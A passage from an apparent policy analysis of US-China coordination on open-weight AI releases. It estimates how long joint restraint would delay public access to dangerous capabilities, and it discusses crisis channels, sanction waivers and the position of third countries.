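Another worry is that nobody will answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact between technical staff might help, because they could keep talking when ministers would not. American threats to sanction Chinese AI developers are another obstacle, because an honest report could become evidence against a Chinese company. US aviation regulators, who faced a similar problem, often waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. The two governments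 could likewise agree not to base sanctions on reports made through the channel.

### What restraint would buy

Only one of the four proposals, a threshold, might keep a model's weights private. The benefit of withholding a model depends on what everyone else publishes, because a criminal can choose the best model any developer has released. If one developer withholds a model, criminals are delayed only until another developer publishes one that is equally good.

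Raschka's comparison of open and closed models gives a rough idea of the delay. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one was 177 days behind. If these gaps stay the same, a new capability reaches the public as open weights after

the shortest gap among the developers that still publish.

The calculation also requires a figure for developers in other countries, so the table uses a purely illustrative lag of 300 days for their best open-weight model.

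| Who stops publishing leading models | Gap for the best remaining open model | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93 days | – |
| American developers | 93 days | None |
| Chinese developers | 177 days | 84 days |
| Both | 300 days (assumed) | 207 days |

Chinese restraint alone would create a delay of a little under three months, while American restraint alone would create none because people could still download the better Chinese model. Once China had stopped, American restraint would add another 123 days. The United States therefore has little reason to restrict its developers first but some reason to do so together with China.

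Beijing's position is less attractive. If China acted alone, its companies would lose foreign users, outside improvements to their models and influence over technical standards. American open-weight developers would gain many of those users. Every country would benefit from the added safety, including those that gave up nothing. China would bear most of the losses, even though its restraint would have the larger effect.

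A conditional promise would solve part of this problem, since each side would hold back only while the other did, but one side would still give up more than the other. The United States might have to offer something else, such as early information about what its closed models can do. Chinese officials could use test results from American laboratories to anticipate what their own companies may soon be able to publish. In return, China could give notice of its open releases. Both sides would get information they need without having to stop publishing.

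### How far to trust the calculation

The 84 days depend on when American companies happened to release closed models. Closed models first reached Ergo's score on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, and first reached K3.1 Pro's on 1 September. Ergo and K3.1 Pro are only 14 points apart on the index. If either had scored slightly differently, Raschka's method could match it with another closed release, which could change the delay by weeks or months.

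An average over many tests is also a poor measure of a particular danger. GLM-5.3's lag in cybersecurity, for example, was about twice K3.1 Pro's gap on the general index. Another model could be average overall but unusually good at biology. To estimate how long Chinese restraint would delay a hacking ability, officials would need to compare the best Chinese and American open models on the same hacking tests. The delay could be far longer than three months, or close to zero if the American model was already as good at hacking.

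The gaps would also change if a country stopped publishing. Many American open-weight models are adaptations of Chinese ones, so without new Chinese releases to build on, American developers might fall further behind, which would lengthen the delay. On the other hand, a company such as OpenAI could see an opportunity and publish a stronger model than it otherwise would have. The American gap exists partly because companies choose to keep their best models closed, and they can quickly reverse that choice.

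Meanwhile, people could keep improving the weights they already have. A group that fine-tuned K3.1 Pro for hacking might produce a more dangerous tool than the next general model would have been.

### Developers in other countries

A joint limit would lose much of its value if a third country produced a good substitute. If a French or South Korean company published a model only 120 days behind the leading closed models, Chinese restraint would delay comparable open weights by 27 days, and American restraint would add no further delay. The company could build its model by adapting Chinese weights that are already public, as the city government of Rio de Janeiro did with Qwen.

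Training a new leading model is still expensive, and few organisations outside the United States and China have enough chips to do it. The two governments could try to persuade those few to accept the same limits, as Washington and Moscow did when they drafted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s and then brought in other countries. Trump is unlikely to support this. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

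Other governments might also object. China has promoted open models to many poorer countries that cannot realistically train their own. These countries could see a US-China agreement as an attempt by two powers to keep the best technology for themselves. A limit only on models with proven dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than one based on size or general performance, because these countries would still have access to most useful models.
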